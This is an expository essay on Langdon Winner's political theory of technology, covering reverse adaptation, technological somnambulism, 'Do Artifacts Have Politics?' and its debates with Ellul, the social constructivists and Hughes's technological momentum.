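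Another of Winner's cases weakens his argument. On 1 August 1914, after ordering mobilisation, Kaiser Wilhelm heard that Britain might keep France neutral, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to halt the advance in the west. Moltke answered that this was impossible. The arrangements had taken a year to complete, and a single army corps needed 140 trains, with as many again for its supplies. Winner presents the Kaiser as helpless to stop a machine he had started. But he also reports that the historian Barbara Tuchman found evidence that the plan could have been halted. If so, the Kaiser gave way to a general whose claim he did not know enough to challenge.

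Organisations that pursue their own interests can produce reverse adaptation, provided enough people depend on them, so it does not require a technology with laws of its own. But Melman's formula leaves out this dependence, which technology does much to create. A government can let a shoe manufacturer fail far more easily than an electricity supplier, and even a well-meaning new owner would still have to supply power. People who read for speed are not obviously under anyone's control either. Winner later objected, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986), that explaining everything by social forces implies, taken literally, that technical things do not matter at all. In *Autonomous Technology* he offers his theory as a supplement to theories of interest groups and class. That position is easier to defend than his claim that anyone in power would be forced to act in roughly the same way.

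The dispute also affects how one assigns blame. After American soldiers massacred civilians at My Lai in Vietnam, Lieutenant William Calley's defence argued that he was an insignificant part of the army's vast machinery, while his superiors said they could not have known what was happening in the field. Winner observes that closeness to the killing and distance from it both served as excuses. In such a case, someone who follows Melman's advice to find the decision-makers may find nobody, though a guilty commander would also want investigators to believe there was nobody to find.

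### Technology as legislation

In his last chapter, Winner returns to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, which he thinks the films have badly misrepresented. In the novel, Victor Frankenstein runs away on the night he brings his creature to life. The creature is harmless at first and turns to revenge only after people repeatedly reject it. Winner reads the story as one about neglect. He thinks modern societies also release powerful inventions without planning for their place in human life, and that most people prefer to enjoy the results without thinking about how they work.

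The reformers of the 1970s mostly argued that technology needs legislation. They wanted to predict risks, calculate costs and distribute both more fairly. Winner replies that technology *is* legislation, because a power network or a factory layout shapes what people do much as a law would, usually without public debate. He compares the modern public to founding fathers who slept through the constitutional convention of 1787, and says "somnambulism" describes the situation better than determinism. If technology is legislation, different political ideals need different technologies, and people who want a democracy should think about which systems are compatible with it. The comparison with law also helps Melman's case, because laws have legislators, and we can ask who they are and whom they represent.

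Winner sketches some principles for better technology. Non-experts should be able to understand it, later generations should be able to change it, and it should not make people too dependent. Those who will live with it should help design it. Almost at once he calls such proposals utopian, because existing technologies occupy the available space and resources, and nobody knows how to build real alternatives.

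His method for acquiring that knowledge is "epistemological Luddism", or Luddism as a way of knowing. In Winner's account, the original Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines, asked whether a new device improved the product and the work. Winner wants people to disconnect a technology for a time, rather than smash it, and study what happens. A group might agree to give up cars, televisions or telephones, record the cravings and difficulties that follow, and then decide whether to take the device back and on what terms. People who want to reform a school or a business could disconnect some of its technical links in the same way. He thinks the most significant option is to stop repairing large systems as they break down. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann traces epistemological Luddism to twentieth-century modernism, in art as well as politics.

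The personal experiments are practical but would reveal little about large systems. Someone who gives up the telephone while everyone else keeps one learns what it is like to be cut off, not what it is like to live in a society without telephones. Refusing repairs would teach more, but Winner's list of overextended systems includes water supply and sewers. Since he also rules out any act that would endanger life or safety, it is unclear how much he could let fail.

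Ellul placed his hopes in what Winner calls "the defiant, self-assertive, free individual". Winner thinks this offers something but looks trivial beside the size of the problem, as do the other remedies he considers, including some of his own. Ellul's theory also makes it difficult to go beyond individual defiance, since any organised method of resisting technique would itself be a technique. Winner can propose a method because he does not think technique is a single thing. If large systems are separate enough to resist central control, people may be able to disconnect one and learn from it while the others keep running. But his account of how closely such systems depend on one another suggests that the others could not keep running for long.

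## How did Winner's reworking enter science and technology studies?

Winner wrote *Autonomous Technology* as a political theorist. Bennett (2021), in *Technopolitics in a Twilight Civilization*, thinks the strongest influence on him was Sheldon Wolin, who taught and advised him at Berkeley. The book's early reviewers were not specialists in science and technology studies (STS), the study of how science, technology and society shape one another. Jay Van Hook reviewed it in the *Reformed Journal*, a Christian magazine, together with a book by the Dutch philosopher Egbert Schuurman. Victor Ferkiss, a political scientist at Georgetown University, reviewed it in the *American Political Science Review* in 1978 and reviewed Ellul's *The Technological System* three years later. Ellul had published that book in French in 1977, the same year as Winner's, so neither book is a reply to the other.

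Most STS scholars know Winner through a short essay, "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", published in the journal *Daedalus* in 1980. When the Society for Social Studies of Science gave him its Bernal Prize in 2020, the committee named the essay as his most cited article. Joel Beebe, who has blogged about *Autonomous Technology* and reverse adaptation, says it is a running joke in STS that professors never stop assigning the essay, and he is surprised that people don't talk about the book more.

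### From technique to particular machines

In the essay, Winner sums up his theory of technological politics in a few lines. He keeps both technological imperatives and reverse adaptation, and he still calls the theory a "necessary complement to, rather than a replacement for" theories that explain technology by social forces.

Winner made his largest change in an endnote to "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980). In 1977 he had defended the breadth of Ellul's "technique", but here he sets it aside because his purposes are "more limited", and says he will speak of technologies, meaning particular pieces or systems of hardware. This makes his question easier to answer. Ellul counted bureaucracy as part of technique, so he could not very well ask whether technique requires bureaucracy. If "technology" means a railway or a reactor, one can ask whether running it requires a hierarchy, and look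 for cases where people managed without one.

Winner describes two ways in which artifacts can be political. In the first, the design of a device settles a dispute. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed pneumatic moulding machines in his Chicago reaper factory, at an estimated cost of $500,000. They made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years. By then unskilled workers on the new machines had replaced the skilled moulders who had organised a union, and the union had been destroyed. The case fits Melman's account much better than Ellul's, because a known employer gave up efficiency to use a machine against known opponents.

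Winner's best-known example is the low bridges over the Long Island parkways. Following Robert Caro's biography of the planner Robert Moses, he says Moses built them low to keep out buses, and with them poor and black New Yorkers. The sociologist Bernward Joerges objected in 1999 that the rules already barred buses from the parkways. If so, the height of the bridges is poor evidence of what Moses wanted, and perhaps made little difference. Anyone who infers a purpose from an object's shape needs separate evidence of both the purpose and the effect.

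Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester avoids this problem because his argument about it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which cost more than $50,000 and made sense only for large growers. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while production rose. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner accepts that the inventors didn't intend to concentrate the industry. He blames the long habit at publicly funded agricultural colleges of doing research that suits big business.

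This is close to technological drift, except that Winner now thinks it was fairly predictable who would benefit. He writes that "the technological deck has been stacked long in advance". The change improves his theory because it allows for unequal power without requiring a conspiracy.

### What a technology requires

Winner's second group consists of technologies that are political by their nature. He starts from Friedrich Engels, who argued against the anarchists in 1872 that a revolution would not abolish authority in a cotton mill. The workers would own the mill, but the steam engine would still determine their hours. Winner distinguishes the claim that a technology requires certain social relations from the weaker claim that it is more compatible with some than with others, which people often confuse. Many supporters of solar power argued only that it was more compatible with democracy,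 not that it required democracy.

Winner accepts the stronger claim for the atom bomb, which he thinks must have a rigid chain of command under any government. He is more cautious about industry. The historian Alfred Chandler had shown that hierarchies of salaried managers could run the American railways, while small family firms could not. That does not rule out a third arrangement, and Winner mentions car assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as possible examples, but he leaves the question open. This is a sensible retreat from the conclusion he drew from the Soviet Union in 1977.

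Reverse adaptation survives in Winner's account of practical necessity. He argues that in societies that depend on large systems, people treat the need to keep a system running as a reason that overrides all others. Someone who appeals to justice or equality is told, "Fine, but that's no way to run a railroad". His most worrying example is recycling plutonium as fuel for power plants, because someone might steal it. The legal scholar Russell Ayres expected that after a theft, the case for overriding civil liberties to recover the plutonium would seem overwhelming. People would still value their liberties but would give them up to make the fuel safe to use. The United States never built a plutonium industry on that scale, so this forecast shows only how the argument would go.

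### Sleepwalking

Winner (2020) recalls in the preface to the second edition of *The Whale and the Reactor* that many social scientists at first dismissed the question in the essay's title as a blunder. The first edition, in 1986, reprinted the essay after *Technologies as forms of life*, a chapter first published three years earlier. In that chapter, Winner (1983) complained that a multi-volume encyclopedia of philosophy had no entry on technology.

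The chapter is the usual source for "technological somnambulism", although Winner had already preferred "somnambulism" to "determinism" in *Autonomous Technology*. He says that people willingly sleepwalk while remaking the conditions of their lives. He gives several reasons. People think of technologies as tools they can pick up and put down. Those who make a device seldom use it, so neither makers nor users think much about what it does to a way of life. New arrangements also become ordinary so quickly that nobody notices them. As an example, Winner describes a pedestrian and a driver meeting on a street. Two walkers would stop and talk, but these two can barely exchange a greeting. Studies of the car's "impact" on pollution or accidents would miss this. Winner instead asks, "As we 'make things work,' what kind of world are we making?", a question quoted in The Jung Page's *On Technologies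 as Forms of Life and Other Matters*.

Somnambulism is an attitude, and drift is what happens when enough people have it. The shift helps Winner because sleepwalkers can wake up, whereas under strict determinism people could only watch. But the word fits his own examples badly. The California farmworkers were already paying attention. Their lawyers sued the university over the harvester and other machines, arguing that it was spending public money to benefit a few private interests. Paying closer attention would not have helped the farmworkers, because what they lacked was power.

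The 1986 book reached people outside political theory. The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, who had run Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reviewed it for *The Scientist* in *A Wake-Up Call for Technological Somnambulists* and thought Winner was at his best as "an artful social critic". David Dickson of the *New York Times Book Review*, quoted on the Goodreads page for *The Whale and the Reactor*, called Winner's questions pressing and suggested that such a young field could perhaps do no more than identify them.

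The Ethics Unwrapped glossary from the University of Texas now applies Winner's idea of *technological somnambulism* to artificial intelligence. Its entry lists lost jobs, terrorism, bias, hacking and human extinction, and urges people not to sleepwalk through the changes. Experts already debate these dangers in public, whereas Winner was more concerned with changes that nobody thinks to debate. In the glossary's other example, which is closer to his meaning, an Amish community considered how telephones would affect its life together and installed only one, in the centre of the settlement, for emergencies.

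### The constructivists and the bicycle

While Winner was arguing that artifacts have politics, sociologists were developing a different account of where artifacts come from. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) took their method from the sociology of science. David Bloor had argued that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. X-rays exist and N-rays, which a French physicist announced in 1903, do not, but on Bloor's view a sociologist should not attribute belief in X-rays to evidence and belief in N-rays to prejudice. Pinch and Bijker applied the same rule to machines. They held that saying a design succeeded because it worked explains nothing, since the historian has to explain how people came to agree that it worked.

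Pinch and Bijker's example is the bicycle. In the 1870s the standard model was the high-wheeled Ordinary. Athletic young men liked it partly because it was dangerous, while for many women and older people it was unsafe. Pinch and Bijker use the term "interpretative flexibility" to describe how different social groups saw different machines in the same object and wanted different improvements. The air tyre began as a remedy for vibration, which sporting riders did not regard as a problem. They accepted the tyre as a way to go faster once bicycles fitted with it won races. Such a settlement is called "closure", and after it the winning design looks like the one engineers had been working towards all along.

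Pinch and Bijker's study is strong evidence against the idea that each invention follows from the last by technical logic. It also counts against Ellul's picture of steady rational improvement, since the groups they studied disagreed about what counted as an improvement. But it doesn't refute Winner's idea of drift, because it explains how one artifact got its form, while drift concerns the combined effect of many. Drift can also occur when people agree on what an artifact is for, as the Skolt herders did about the snowmobile.

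Winner replied in 1993 with the essay *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. A black box is a device that people use without asking how it works, and the constructivists had promised to open it. Winner thought they described in rich detail how technologies were made but said almost nothing about how the finished technologies affected people's lives. The empty box, which he had used in 1977 to mean that nobody controlled the machine, now meant that the investigators had left out what mattered.

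Winner also asked who decides which groups are relevant. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, a later guide to the method, counts a group as relevant when its members "explicitly attribute a meaning to that artifact", and researchers find such groups by looking for people who talk about the artifact in the same way. People whom the designers never consulted, or who did not hear about the device until it was finished, may leave no record of such talk, so researchers can miss them. Winner had made a similar complaint about pluralist political science in 1977. His objection is a warning about the method rather than a refutation, because a careful constructivist can look for the missing groups.

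Winner also charged that constructivists take no moral or political position on what they study. Eduardo Aibar answered him in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*. Aibar considers this Winner's most important objection and concedes that most constructivists had not made evaluation their main subject. He refuses even to discuss the complaint that constructivists were disrespectful to the older "popes" of technology studies.

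Much of the quarrel is about what to study. Winner had already said in 1980 that understanding flexible technologies requires studying the people who can influence their design, and Pinch and Bijker could agree. They would disagree about the atom bomb. Winner holds that its physical properties force a certain kind of command on any society that keeps one. A strict constructivist would reply that people's beliefs about those properties, and about what counts as safe control, also have a social history. That is true, but a bomb can destroy a city whatever people believe about it, and it is hard to see how reinterpreting it could remove the need to control who sets it off.

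### Momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes offered a way to combine the two approaches. He argued that people have most control over a technology when it is young and that a large system becomes harder to steer as it matures, which he called technological momentum. Winner had similarly argued in his 1980 essay that choice is widest "the very first time" a technology is introduced and shrinks as money, equipment and habits build up around it.

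The likeness does not prove influence. Hughes had published his first study of momentum in 1969, eight years before *Autonomous Technology*, and the notes to Winner's essay do not cite him. The study concerned hydrogenation, a high-pressure chemical process that the German company BASF had developed. After the First World War, BASF had expert staff and expensive plant, and its managers looked for new products that would use them, eventually settling on petrol made from coal. This cost more than ordinary petrol, and in 1933 IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, made an agreement with the Nazi government that guaranteed a market for the fuel.

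NASA's search for a mission after the moon landings fits the same pattern, but Hughes's explanation is less mysterious. Momentum consists of investments, trained people and careers, so it is clear who is pushing and why. Hughes therefore denied that mature systems become autonomous, and he set out his theory in a 1987 collection he edited with Pinch and Bijker. Momentum explains why managers keep a system going, but it does not explain why the public comes to want what the system supplies, which is also part of reverse adaptation.

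### How later readers pair Winner with Ellul

Later writers often treat Winner and Ellul as holding one position. Brey, in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, cites Ellul's 1954 book and Winner's 1977 book together as works that presuppose technological determinism, a view that critics called empirically inadequate. This is unfair to Winner, who had rejected strong determinism. The label also harmed him in the field. Shaw Garlock, in *Contemporary Approaches for the Study of Technology and Society*, describes a 2001 essay in which Winner complained that many scholars there devoted themselves to discrediting determinism and that talk of technological imperatives had gone out of style. The critic Evgeny Morozov recommends Winner's book but describes it as a survey of what other people thought about technology, which also leaves little room for Winner's own theory.

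More sympathetic readers also pair Winner with Ellul. *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff* (Hanks and Hanks 2015) presents them as allies who both show that no elite controls the technological system. It applies Winner's term "reverse adaptation" to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, in which the United States Congress limited what nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident. Without the limit, insurance would have cost too much for the industry to exist. The example fits Winner's account of how large systems secure the conditions they need. It is less clearly a case of people changing their ends to suit their means, and Hanks and Hanks stress the companies' lobbying, which is what Melman would have looked for.

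The best-documented influence of technological politics came through people close to Winner. The psychologist Ernst Schraube spent a year in Winner's department in 1998 and became his friend. In *Langdon Winner's Theory of Technological Politics*, Schraube (2021) credits Winner with helping to set up a degree at Roskilde University in Denmark that combines the study of people, technology and design. Schraube keeps the part of the theory closest to drift. He thinks the unintended effects of artifacts matter even more politically than the intended ones, because nobody has adequately imagined them.

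When he accepted the Bernal Prize, Winner (2021) recalled in *The Democratic Shaping of Technology* that he had urged the technology assessment movement to read critics such as Ellul, Marcuse and Mumford. In 1977 he had thought technology assessment a mere patch. Now he mourned the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress had created in 1972 and closed in 1995, though he admitted that it "was never especially consequential". He wanted Congress to revive it, with a council of ordinary citizens, perhaps chosen at random, in each of the 435 congressional districts.
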